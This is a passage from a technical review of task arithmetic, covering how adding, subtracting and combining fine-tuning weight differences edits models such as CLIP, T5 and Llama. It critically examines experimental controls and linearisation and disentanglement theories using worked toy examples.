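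Other work suggests that a sum of function vectors would have the same limits as the individual vectors. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* finds that the effect of examples on the hidden state varies from query to query, which no fixed vector can reproduce. A sum of fixed vectors is also fixed, so it cannot reproduce this variation either. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors in Qwen3 models are local in time and in the scope of the task they cover. A task with several steps may therefore have no single position in the text where one vector, summed or extracted, represents the whole task.

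## Adding and subtracting task vectors in model weights

Task vectors, the differences between fine-tuned and pre-trained weights, change the model itself and not just one run of it. To edit a model, Ilharco and colleagues combine task vectors into a new vector, τ_new, and add a multiple of it to the pre-trained weights, θ_pre:

θ_new = θ_pre + λ·τ_new

The scaling coefficient λ sets the strength of the edit. With a single task vector and λ = 1, the result is just the fine-tuned model, so that case shows nothing about arithmetic. The evidence comes from three other operations:

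| Operation | τ_new | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | −τ | A model that has lost the task |
| Addition | τ_A + τ_B + … | One model that performs all the tasks |
| Analogy | τ_C + τ_B − τ_A | A model that performs a fourth task, D |

The analogy has the form "A is to B as C is to D", which makes it the weight-space counterpart of *king* − *man* + *woman*. In all these experiments, the fine-tuned models start from the same pre-trained weights.

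### Subtracting a task

Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on three sizes of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, including makes of car, satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and subtracted each task vector from the pre-trained weights. As a control, they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These are the averages for the largest model:

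| Edit | Tasks to forget | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Subtract the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Add a random vector of the same length | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Train the model to get the task wrong | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector does little harm to task performance, so the direction of the task vector matters, not only its length. Mixing the weights from the last row with the pre-trained weights gave a better trade-off between the two columns than subtraction did, so subtraction is not the best way to forget.

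They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights. The share of toxic texts among 1,000 samples fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9. In the smallest GPT-2, the share of toxic texts fell only from 3.7% to 2.5%.

The side effects are small partly because of how the researchers chose λ. For images, they used the largest value that preserved 95% of ImageNet accuracy, and for text, the largest that kept perplexity within 0.5 of its original value. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) instead fixed λ in advance and added a second control, CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. At λ = 1, accuracy on the removed task fell from 58.3% to 28.2%. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, but CIFAR-100 accuracy fell by 13.4,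 so a small loss on one control does not rule out a large loss on another.

### Adding tasks

The results for addition are stronger. Ilharco and colleagues report normalised accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on a task divided by that of a model fine-tuned on that task alone. Adding the vectors for two image tasks gave a normalised accuracy of 98.9%. With all eight task vectors available, the best sum reached 91.2%, while a single model trained jointly on all eight tasks reached 99.4%. For comparison, the largest CLIP model scores about 69% on this scale before any editing (calculated from its accuracies on the separate tasks).

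Adding task vectors also worked with models that other people had trained. The researchers downloaded six versions of the language model T5, fine-tuned for tasks such as sentiment analysis, question answering and summarisation. Models made by adding two task vectors kept 96.7% of the specialised models' performance on average.

Park and Cho provide the single-vector control that the studies of function vectors lacked, although for a different kind of weight change. They record how fine-tuning one model shifts the similarity between images and text labels. They then calculate a change to another model's last layer that reproduces the shift. Over 3,360 combinations of tasks and models, the average accuracies were:

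| Edit | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| Edit for task A | 80.6% | 59.9% |
| Edit for task B | 59.5% | 73.9% |
| Sum of both edits | 79.1% | 72.6% |

Each edit improves only its own task, so neither edit alone accounts for the sum's improvement on both. On each task, the sum does a little over one point worse than that task's own edit alone.

Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of different image tasks are typically close to perpendicular, and they speculate that adding them does little damage because this limits interference. The largest cosines were between related tasks, such as the three that involve reading digits and the two that use satellite images. Two random directions among millions of weights would also be almost exactly perpendicular, so near-zero cosines are not a sign of careful organisation.

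### How overlap causes interference

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies each input entry by the matching weight and adds the products. Both weights start at zero. Task A has the input (1, 0), task B has the input (0.6, 0.8), and the correct output for both is 1.

Fine-tuning on task A moves the weights to (1,0), and fine-tuning on task B moves them to (0.6,0.8). Each set of weights gives an output of 1 on its own task. Since the pre-trained weights are zero, these weights are the task vectors, and their cosine is 0.6. Their sum is (1.6,0.8), which gives 1.6 on task A and 0.96 + 0.64 = 1.6 on task B. Both outputs are too high because each task vector also raises the output on the other task.

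If B's input had been (0,1), its task vector would have been (0,1) too. The sum (1,1) would then have given the right output on both tasks.

Scaling can hide the overlap. With λ = 0.625, the overlapping sum becomes (1,0.5), which again gives 1 on both tasks. This repair works because the two tasks overshoot by the same amount. Now give the model a third weight and a third task, C, that depends only on that weight:

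| Strength | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| λ = 0.625 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |

No single λ gets all three right. The more tasks there are, the less likely it is that one coefficient will suit them all.

In this example, perpendicular task vectors never interfere, because each one points along its task's input. But in a deep network, the effect of a weight change depends on other weights and on the input, so one task's change can disturb another task even when their vectors are exactly perpendicular.

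### Three experiments with task analogies

Ilharco and colleagues tried the analogy on actual kings and queens. They collected 50 images each of kings, queens, men and women and fine-tuned CLIP on each group separately. To simulate learning a new concept, they gave every group the same label, "something". For kings, they then computed

τ_queen + τ_man − τ_woman

and asked the edited model to choose between "something" and the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The largest model labelled all the kings correctly and the smallest 30% of them, up from zero in both cases. ImageNet accuracy fell by about one point.

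This result is much weaker evidence than it looks. The unedited model scores zero because "something" is not a normal label for a king. The test also doesn't require the model to distinguish kings from queens, since the correct label for both is "something". A model that labeled every picture of a person "something" would get a perfect score. The task vector for queens might produce that behavior by itself, but the paper does not report the score for that vector alone.

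A second experiment used 125 categories that appear both as ImageNet photographs and in a collection of human sketches. The researchers split the categories into two groups, which gave four tasks. With dogs and lions standing for the two groups, the vector for sketches of lions is

τ_(sketched dogs) + τ_(photographed lions) − τ_(photographed dogs)

Averaged over the four tasks and three CLIP models, accuracy rose by 3.4 points over the pre-trained model, about as much as it did from training on roughly a hundred labelled examples. The average gain was 6.3 points when the target was sketches and only 0.5 when it was photographs. Fine-tuning on sketches of dogs may improve accuracy on sketches in general, including those of lions, which would produce the same pattern without any analogy. The paper again gives no result for the sketch vector alone.

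One result suggests, but doesn't prove, that the subtraction helped. When the researchers tuned a separate coefficient for each vector, the best values averaged 0.32 for the two added vectors and 0.28 for the subtracted one. If subtraction were useless or harmful, one might expect its coefficient to be near zero. But the average would also be well above zero if accuracy hardly depended on that coefficient, because the best value in each case would then be largely a matter of chance.

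The third experiment has the best comparison. Its aim was to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp reviews. The researchers started with a T5 model fine-tuned on labelled Amazon reviews, then added the difference between two task vectors from plain language modelling, one trained on Yelp text and one on Amazon text. They also did the reverse, with Amazon as the target:

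| Target and model | Fine-tuned on the other site | Analogy | Fine-tuned on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, T5-small | 88.6% | 89.9% | 91.1% |
| Yelp, T5-base | 92.3% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Yelp, T5-large | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Amazon, T5-small | 87.9% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Amazon, T5-base | 90.8% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Amazon, T5-large | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The second column shows the first term of the analogy used alone. The full expression scores higher in all six cases, by 0.9 points on average. However, the researchers searched 121 combinations of two coefficients, including one that reproduces the second column, so choosing the best combination would tend to produce some gain anyway. They also gave both language-modelling vectors the same coefficient, so we can't tell whether subtracting the Amazon text mattered or whether adding the Yelp text was enough.

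### The analogy against its own terms

Park and Cho ran the controls that are missing from the image experiments. They followed the design with photographs and sketches, using DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same 345 categories in six visual styles. They split the categories arbitrarily into halves and held out each of the four tasks in turn. They did this for six families of image-text models, which gives 24 cases. Their expression is

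τ_(other style, same categories) − λ·τ_(other style, other categories) + τ_(same style, other categories)

Here λ scales only the subtracted vector. Setting λ = 1 gives the full analogy, and λ = 0 gives the sum of the two positive terms. A separate coefficient, fixed in advance at 0.5, scales the whole edit.

They also built a second set of tasks that should favour the analogy. It divides the categories into natural and manufactured things, a division that means something, and replaces the sketches with paintings, which are closer to photographs. These are the accuracies on the held-out task, using ordinary task vectors:

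| Edit | Arbitrary halves, photographs and sketches | Natural and manufactured, photographs and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.99% | 87.88% |
| First positive term alone | 90.63% | 88.47% |
| Second positive term alone | 90.80% | 88.70% |
| Full analogy (λ = 1) | 90.90% | 88.61% |
| No subtraction (λ = 0) | 91.05% | 88.88% |
| The held-out task's own vector | 92.17% | 90.76% |

The full analogy improves on the unedited model by 0.91 and 0.73 points. Using only the better of the two positive terms in each of the 24 cases gives slightly larger gains of 0.95 and 0.91 points. Adding both positive terms without the subtraction beats the better single term by only 0.11 and 0.09 points.

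Picking the better term after seeing the results somewhat favours the single terms. A fairer comparison might use the second positive term every time. The full analogy then scores 0.10 points higher than that term alone on the first set and 0.09 points lower on the second. Park and Cho compare these margins with a standard error of 0.87 points, but that figure applies to a single case of 1,200 images, and an average over 24 cases is more precise. Even a real gain of 0.10 points would be too small to matter.

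The subtraction distinguishes an analogy from a sum of related tasks, but here it had no measurable benefit. Across the two sets and two editing methods, leaving it out worked better in 14 to 18 of the 24 cases. At double strength, the full expression did worse than no edit, while a single term still helped slightly.

The control implies that a gain over the unedited model is not evidence that the weights encode an analogy, because training on one related task can produce the same gain. Linzen's baselines showed the same problem with word analogies, where the nearest neighbour of *b* was often the right answer without any offset.

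As with the function vectors for list tasks, an exact parallelogram would make the computed vector score the same as the held-out task's own vector. But in the last row of the table, the full analogy achieves only 42% of the gain from the held-out task's vector on the first set and 25% on the second. The interaction term of these task vectors is therefore not zero, although accuracy doesn't show how large it is.

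### How far the two studies are comparable

Park and Cho take their first design from the earlier study of photographs and sketches, but they changed several things that could affect the result:

| | Ilharco and colleagues | Park and Cho |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 125 | 345 |
| Models | Three sizes of CLIP | Six families, all large |
| Fine-tuning | Ordinary | Low-rank |
| Strength | Tuned on held-out data | Fixed in advance |
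| Average accuracy before editing | 79% to 88% | 90% |
| Gain of the analogy over no edit | 3.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Single-term control | No | Yes |

Low-rank fine-tuning restricts each layer's change to a few independent directions. The most important difference between the two studies is probably how much room there was for improvement. In the newer study, even the held-out task's own vector adds only two or three points, so an analogy could gain little. In the earlier one, unedited accuracy on sketches was as low as 68%. The null result therefore doesn't refute the earlier gains on sketches, which might survive the same control, but it does mean that they can't count as evidence for an analogy until someone runs that control. The sentiment experiment is even less comparable, since it uses text, a different model and different training objectives for its two kinds of vector.

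There is also a geometric reason to expect task analogies to fail. Suppose that four task vectors have the same length and are all perpendicular to each other. Then τ_C + τ_B − τ_A is perpendicular to τ_D, although the analogy requires them to be equal. The interaction term is twice as long as each task vector and 1.4 times as long as each offset, so the vectors don't form even an approximate parallelogram. Yet the same four vectors would be ideal for addition according to the usual explanation, because none overlaps with another.

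Addition therefore works better when task vectors have nothing in common, but an analogy needs them to share parts that the subtraction can cancel. The near-zero cosines that Ilharco and colleagues report come from eight largely unrelated tasks. Tasks with the same categories or the same style may well overlap more, but an analogy would also require the shared parts to be the ones that the subtraction cancels.

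### More tasks and larger language models

Adding task vectors gets harder as the number of tasks grows. In the original image experiments, the best model often used only some of the available vectors. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty and proposes replacing a large collection of task vectors with a smaller number of weighted averages. In some settings, half as many vectors worked better than the full set, so a vector doesn't have to correspond to one task to be useful for addition.

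*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) systematically tests addition in more recent language models. It fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters for five skills: following instructions, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. It then merged the five specialists using eight methods. In the pre-trained models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, the best methods kept about 80% of the specialists' performance. In those of 8 and 9 billion, merging consistently kept over 90%. Merging also worked better on models that had already been trained to follow instructions, perhaps because the specialists then differ less from one another.

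Plain addition with a tuned λ ranked in the middle. The most reliable method was Localize-and-Stitch, which finds a small set of important weights for each skill and transfers only those. Training one model on all five skills generally gave better results on those skills than merging did, but merged models retained more of the base model's other knowledge.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took a less orderly collection. For each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, they downloaded twelve public fine-tuned versions, whose purposes ranged from finance to home automation, and merged random subsets. They measured the average change on 16 general benchmarks, in points relative to the base model:

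| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

TIES removes small and conflicting changes, and Model Stock moves the merged weights back towards the base model. TSV-Merge makes the main directions of different task vectors perpendicular before combining them, while Iso-C gives all the directions in the sum equal strength. TSV-Merge and Iso-C reduce interference when tasks are clearly separate, but here they hurt performance. Task arithmetic and Model Stock both improved steadily as the number of models grew, but task arithmetic improved far more.

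The benchmarks measure general ability, not the specialities of the twelve versions, so the result doesn't show that twelve skills add up in one model. The paper's formula adds the task vectors at full strength, but its discussion describes the method as one that "effectively averages task vectors". An average of twelve vectors contains only a twelfth of each and mainly preserves what they have in common. The individual versions scored on average 1.1 points below the base model, so the gain may come from averaging out the damage specific to each.

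A smaller test in the same study gives better evidence that merging can combine skills. When Hitit and colleagues merged specialist models in mathematics and medicine, the joint model did nearly as well in each field as a model merged from that field's specialists alone.

The two studies rank the methods differently, probably in part because one merges models specialized in different skills and the other merges a random assortment of models. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) also notes that performance depends on the model and the settings, and that a simple linear merge can beat more elaborate methods.

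### Tuned strengths and edited vectors

If tasks were fully independent, adding every task vector at λ = 1 would give each task the same output as its own fine-tuned model, and λ would not need tuning. Ilharco and colleagues found instead that values between 0.3 and 0.5 were usually close to the best, and that the best value varied a lot from case to case. Success after tuning shows that the sum works at some value of λ. As in the two-weight example, a well-chosen λ can hide interference that would be obvious at λ = 1.

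Tuning also requires examples of the tasks, usually with labels, though the arithmetic itself does not. He et al. found that searching for good settings can take longer than the rest of the merging process. Besides tuning λ, researchers can also select which task vectors to add. Ilharco et al. tried 427 public models as sources of an extra task vector and kept the best one for each of four language tasks. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6.

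Some of the effect remains even without tuning the strength. Park and Cho added pairs of ordinary task vectors, each scaled to a quarter of its full strength, a value fixed in advance. Accuracy still rose from 58.7% to 78.5% on one task and from 58.0% to 79.1% on the other. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning evidently appears well before full strength, which makes it possible to combine several weakened task vectors.

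Methods that edit the vectors before adding them raise a different issue. TIES works in three steps:

1. It keeps only the largest entries of each task vector and sets the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, it decides whether the task vectors on the whole favour an increase or a decrease.
3. It discards the entries that go the other way and combines those that remain.

The second step makes task A's contribution depend on the task vectors of all the other tasks, whereas under additivity it would be fixed. Good results from TIES therefore show that removing conflicts between task vectors helps, not that the vectors are additive.

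Removing them can also hurt performance. In the two-weight model, let B's input be (−0.6,0.8), so that the task vectors are (1,0) and (−0.6,0.8). Their plain sum, (0.4,0.8), gives 0.4 on both tasks, and scaling it by λ = 2.5 would correct both. The sign rule discards −0.6 and leaves (1,0.8), which gives the right output on A but only 0.04 on B. Real task vectors have far more entries and much more redundancy, so this example shows only that the rule can improve one task while making another worse.

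Task vectors contain considerable redundancy. *Souper-Model* (2025) describes DARE, a method that randomly deletes 90% to 99% of a task vector's entries and enlarges the rest to compensate, without degrading the model. Using DARE before adding task vectors therefore makes collisions between them rarer. DARE's success also means that many very different vectors can produce the same ability.

### Shared capabilities and separate representations

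When adding task vectors produces a model that performs well on each task, it shows that one network can hold several capabilities at once, and that the weight changes learned for one can survive the addition of those learned for another. Developers already use this method. According to He and colleagues, the language model Command A combines separately trained specialist models in this way.

However, a model can have two capabilities that share no parts. Ilharco and colleagues compared the sum of two task vectors at λ = 0.5 with an ensemble, which runs both fine-tuned models and averages their outputs. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracies of the sum and the ensemble had a correlation of 0.99. Because an ensemble keeps the two models separate, this similarity gives no reason to think that task vectors break the tasks down into reusable parts.

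A task vector also does not transfer a skill to a model with different pre-trained weights. Park and Cho added task vectors from one model to another with the same architecture but different pre-trained weights, and accuracy on the two tasks stayed within 0.02 points of its starting level. Fine-tuning changed the models' behavior in more similar ways than it changed their weights. When different models learned the same task, the resulting shifts in similarity between images and labels had a mean cosine of 0.47, compared with 0.23 when one model learned different tasks.

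Adding weight changes also does not imply that the hidden states add. To test that, researchers would have to run the same input through the pre-trained model, the two models with one task vector each, and the model with both, and calculate the interaction term of the four hidden states. Accuracy scores cannot replace this measurement, because a classifier can give the right answer from many different hidden states.

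## Theories of why weight changes add

The simplest explanation of why task vectors add comes from calculus. Over a short enough distance, a smooth curve is close to its tangent line, and a network's output behaves the same way as its weights change. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x with weights θ, and ∇f(x) for the gradient at the pre-trained weights θ_pre, which lists how fast the output changes with each weight. For a small task vector τ,

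f(x; θ_pre + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + τ·∇f(x)

To first order, adding two task vectors changes the network's output by τ_A·∇f(x) + τ_B·∇f(x), which is the sum of the changes that each vector causes alone.

### The cross term and spillover

The next part of the expansion involves the Hessian H, a table that records how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. With both task vectors, the second-order part is

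½ τ_AᵀHτ_A + ½ τ_BᵀHτ_B + τ_AᵀHτ_B

The first two terms also occur when the vectors are used separately. The cross term, τ_AᵀHτ_B, occurs only when both are present. To second order, it is the interaction term of four outputs:

f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither) ≈ τ_AᵀHτ_B

Task vectors can interact even when they are perpendicular, as in a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Suppose both weights start at 1 and the input is 1. If task A raises the first weight by 0.1 and task B raises the second by 0.2, the separate outputs are 1.1 and 1.2. Applying both changes gives 1.32, whereas adding their separate effects would give 1.30, so the cross term is 0.02. With changes ten times as large, the separate outputs are 2 and 3, and the joint output is 6 instead of 4.

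Scaling both vectors by λ multiplies the first-order effects by λ but the cross term by λ². Halving the strength therefore halves the wanted first-order effects but quarters the cross term, which is one reason reduced strengths might work well.

Even when the cross term is zero, merging requires little spillover, meaning that B's vector has little effect on the model's output for A's inputs. The earlier two-weight model with overlapping tasks is exactly linear in its weights, so it has no cross term, yet each task vector raised the other task's output by 0.6.

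The neural tangent kernel, k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), measures how strongly a training step on x changes the output on x′. In the two-weight model, the gradient is the input, so the kernel between (1,0) and (0.6,0.8) is 0.6, which equals the unwanted change.

### Testing the linear explanation

Earlier researchers had suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the first-order expansion holds. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on three versions of CLIP and the eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues had used. They applied ordinary task vectors to the expansion instead of the network. If fine-tuning were linear, the two would perform alike, but the expansion was clearly less accurate on single tasks.

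The non-linear part of the network might matter for single tasks but not for sums. They therefore also added all eight task vectors, with normalised accuracy in brackets:

| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary vectors, ordinary network | 71.4% (76.5%) | 75.5% (80.0%) | 85.1% (88.8%) |
| Ordinary vectors, expansion | 57.1% (81.9%) | 65.0% (85.2%) | 75.2% (90.0%) |
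| Vectors trained in the expansion | 76.5% (85.4%) | 81.3% (86.0%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

The third row is 10 to 14 points below the second, so task addition in these models depends partly on the non-linear part of the network, and the small-change argument can't fully explain it.

The expansion does better on normalised accuracy, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take as a sign that it keeps tasks more separate. Part of this advantage comes from the measure, because the expansion is worse at single tasks, so the unedited model starts closer to the expansion's single-task accuracy. For ViT-B/32, single-task accuracy works out to roughly 70% in the expansion and 93% in the network. By this rough calculation, the sum achieves about two fifths of the possible gain in the expansion and about half in the network.

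Negation is better evidence for their view. Subtracting a task vector from ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy on the unwanted task to 24.0% in the network and 14.8% in the expansion, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic requires a different property, which they call weight disentanglement. Suppose that task A consists of satellite images and task B of photographs of cars, with no image in common. The network is weight-disentangled for these tasks if

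f(x; θ_pre + α_A τ_A + α_B τ_B) = g_A(x; α_A τ_A) + g_B(x; α_B τ_B) + g_0(x)

where g_A is zero except on satellite images, g_B is zero except on cars, and g_0 is zero on both. The output on a satellite image then depends only on the satellite vector, and the output on an image from neither task doesn't change at all. The functions g_A and g_B can be as non-linear as one likes.

The disentanglement error measures departures from this ideal. For each task, it takes the share of answers that differ between a model with both vectors and a model with only the relevant one, then adds the shares for the two tasks. For example, if adding the car vector changes 3% of the answers on satellite images and adding the satellite vector changes 5% of the answers on cars, the error is 0.08.

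They calculated the error on a 20-by-20 grid of strengths from −3 to 3, using 2,048 test images per dataset. The error was low in a region around the pre-trained weights and rose when both strengths exceeded 1, which fits the finding that the best strengths are usually below 1. Larger models had a larger region of low error, and a T5 language model fine-tuned for sentiment analysis and question answering also had such a region.

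A model can have a low error without meeting the definition, because the definition requires equal outputs while the error counts only changes in the chosen answer. A task vector that did nothing would also have an error of zero, so some low-error region around the pre-trained weights is inevitable. The error is therefore informative only at strengths where the vectors substantially improve their own tasks.

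### Fine-tuning a linearised model

Ordinary fine-tuning finds weights that work well in the network but may not work as well in its first-order expansion. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the expansion. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on single tasks, and sums of the resulting task vectors beat sums of ordinary ones by 3.4 to 5.8 points, as the last row of the table shows. Negation also improved. In ViT-B/32, it reduced accuracy on the unwanted task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, while ImageNet accuracy was equally good. However, the linearised model takes two to three times as long to run and needs about twice as much memory to train.

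In a linearised model, the outputs' interaction term is exactly zero for every input and every pair of task vectors, but summed task vectors still reach only 85.4% to 93.5% of single-task accuracy. The remaining loss must come from spillover, or from weakening the vectors to limit it, so exact additivity doesn't guarantee that tasks combine without loss.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also give a condition under which a linearised model has no spillover. The model's kernel splits into basic patterns called eigenfunctions, each of which assigns a number to every input. If each task uses only eigenfunctions that are zero on the other tasks' inputs, there is no spillover between tasks. In a CLIP model trained on satellite images, the eigenfunctions in use were considerably stronger on those images than on cars. This fits with low spillover, although the condition is sufficient but not generally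 necessary.

### The role of pre-training

The architecture alone does not produce disentanglement. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on each task from random weights, it averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks. Adding all eight task vectors to the initial weights gave 5.5%, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%. Linearised training gave 27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% for the sum. A linearised model has no cross term, so spillover from each task vector onto other tasks' inputs can by itself make the addition fail.

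"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" concludes that disentanglement emerges during pre-training. Its comparison between pre-trained and randomly initialized networks is somewhat uneven, because pre-trained CLIP scores 48.4% before any editing. Weak task vectors only need to improve on that score, whereas in a random network they have to supply the whole ability.

CLIP learns from images paired with text, so language might be what separates the tasks. Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024), in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, tested models pre-trained on labelled images or on images alone. These models cannot read the names of new categories, so each task needs its own final classification layer. They trained this layer first, with the rest of the model frozen, and then fine-tuned the rest with the layer frozen. For comparison, they fine-tuned CLIP's image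 encoder the same way.

All the models had a region of low disentanglement error around the pre-trained weights. It was smallest in the models trained without labels and largest in CLIP. Hazimeh and colleagues call disentanglement a general consequence of pre-training, but their accuracies show how little use most of the models could make of it:

| Pre-training of ViT-B/16 | Final layers only | With summed task vectors | Separate fine-tuned models | Best λ |
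|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 72.1% | 73.8% | 90.0% | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, 21,000 categories | 80.7% | 81.7% | 91.7% | 0.05 |
| MAE, no labels | 62.8% | 63.1% | 84.5% | 0.05 |
| DINO, no labels | 82.2% | 82.2% | 90.6% | 0 |
| CLIP, 400 million image–text pairs | 86.3% | 89.8% | 92.9% | 0.10 |

Almost any smooth network would look disentangled when task vectors are added at a twentieth of full strength. The best sum for DINO contains no task vectors, so its normalised accuracy of 90.9% comes entirely from the final layers. Only CLIP gains more than two points in this table, although a larger ImageNet model gained 3.1. CLIP also learned from far more images than the ImageNet models, so its lead may be due more to the amount of data than to language.

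### Averaging weights and averaging features

The results so far concern a network's final output. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the output of each layer, which they call its features. They averaged the weights of two models fine-tuned on different tasks from the same pre-trained weights. The resulting model's features were approximately the average of the two models' features. This property, which they call cross-task linearity, also held when they weighted the two models unequally.

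In tests on image and text models, averaging two models' weights gave features with nearly the same direction and length as the average of the two models' features. These directions also matched much more closely than the directions of the two original models' features matched each other, except where the original features were already very similar.

This recasts task addition as averaging. The weights θ_pre + λ(τ_A + τ_B) lie halfway between θ_pre + 2λτ_A and θ_pre + 2λτ_B, so cross-task linearity implies

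features with both vectors at strength λ ≈ average of the features with each vector alone at strength 2λ

At λ = 0.5, the right-hand side is the average of the two ordinary fine-tuned models. This would explain why Ilharco and colleagues found that a sum at that strength performs much like an ensemble.

Zhou and colleagues also inserted averaged features into a middle layer of the pre-trained ViT-B/32. The remaining layers then performed both tasks, whereas with features from one fine-tuned model they performed only that model's task. The averaged features therefore contain usable information about both tasks.

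If cross-task linearity also holds between the pre-trained model and each model with a single task vector added, the interaction term of the features is zero. Testing cross-task linearity therefore comes close to measuring this interaction, which the accuracy studies did not do. But Zhou and colleagues compared whole feature vectors, and a fine-tuned model's features may differ only slightly from the pre-trained ones. An error that is small relative to the whole vector could still be large relative to the change that one task makes.

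In the second-order expansion, the gap between the averaged features and the features of the averaged weights is about ⅛ dᵀHd, where d is the difference between the two models' weights. Averaging should therefore work when the models are close together and the features curve little along the line between them. Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their own analysis. In small image networks, longer pre-training and greater similarity between pre-training and fine-tuning data strengthened the effect, but the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference.

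They conjecture that pre-trained networks act roughly as linear maps from weights to features. If features changed exactly linearly from the pre-trained to the fine-tuned weights, the first-order expansion would be exact, and using ordinary task vectors in it would not lower accuracy. But doing so lowered CLIP's accuracy by at least ten points when task vectors were summed, so even modest departures from linearity must affect the answers.

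Zhou and colleagues also derive a form of weight disentanglement from cross-task linearity. The derivation assumes that cross-task linearity is transitive, meaning that if it holds between models 1 and 2 and between models 2 and 3, it also holds between 1 and 3. They infer this from their experiments and do not prove it. The theorem shows that the output is a sum of one part per task, but not that each part is zero on the other tasks' inputs, which weight disentanglement also requires. For two tasks A and B, A's part is one third of the output of a model with A's vector at triple strength, and nothing in the derivation makes this zero on B's inputs.

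### Proofs for simplified transformers

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves when task vectors work in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, without linearising the model. Each task is to decide whether its pattern μ or the opposite pattern −μ appears more often in an input that also contains irrelevant tokens. The overlap between tasks A and B is a = μ_A·μ_B.

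They add A's task vector at full strength and B's at strength λ:

| Overlap between the tasks | To perform both tasks | To perform A but fail at B |
|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | λ of about 1 or more | λ of 0 or less |
| Positive | λ of about 1 − a or more | Possible only if the overlap is not too large |
| Negative | No suitable λ | λ in a range of negative values |

In every case, λ must not be too large. The proof works because fine-tuning makes attention concentrate on the task's pattern and aligns the large weights in the next block with μ or −μ. If the patterns for tasks A and B are perpendicular, B's task vector hardly affects how the model processes A's inputs.

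The result relies on the assumption that each task depends on a single direction. Under this assumption, unrelated tasks are so separate that their vectors add at full strength, but Ilharco and colleagues usually got the best results at strengths of 0.3 to 0.5. Real tasks evidently overlap in ways that this model leaves out.

Li and colleagues checked the predictions by training a small vision transformer to tell odd digits from even ones. In the first dataset, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. The second dataset had three versions, in which colour was uninformative, followed nearly the same rule or followed the reverse rule. When colour was uninformative in the second dataset, the best sums scored 92% on the first dataset and 88% on the second. The scores were 96% and 92% when the rules agreed, but only 80% and 63% when the rules conflicted.

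Subtraction lowered accuracy on the second dataset to 50% when colour was uninformative and to 5% when the rule was reversed. A model that labelled every red digit odd would score about the same, so these results may reflect reliance on colour more than forgetting.

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, return to the first-order argument. They prove that a sufficiently wide attention network stays close to its first-order expansion during fine-tuning, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width, so the cross term is small. To rule out spillover, they assume that the two tasks' kernel functions are orthogonal, meaning that the gradient for any input of task A is perpendicular to that for any input of task B. Weight disentanglement then follows, up to a small error.

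Sun and Raskutti defend their assumption by pointing out that task vectors are nearly perpendicular in practice. But this is a weaker condition, since each task vector combines the gradients of many examples, and two combinations can be perpendicular even if the individual gradients are not. They describe the assumption as sufficient, not necessary, and in their experiments with the language model GPT-Neo, addition also worked for some task vectors that were clearly correlated. Together with the non-linear behaviour of CLIP, this suggests that the theorem describes one way task arithmetic can succeed, but not the usual way.

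### Separable outputs and internal parts

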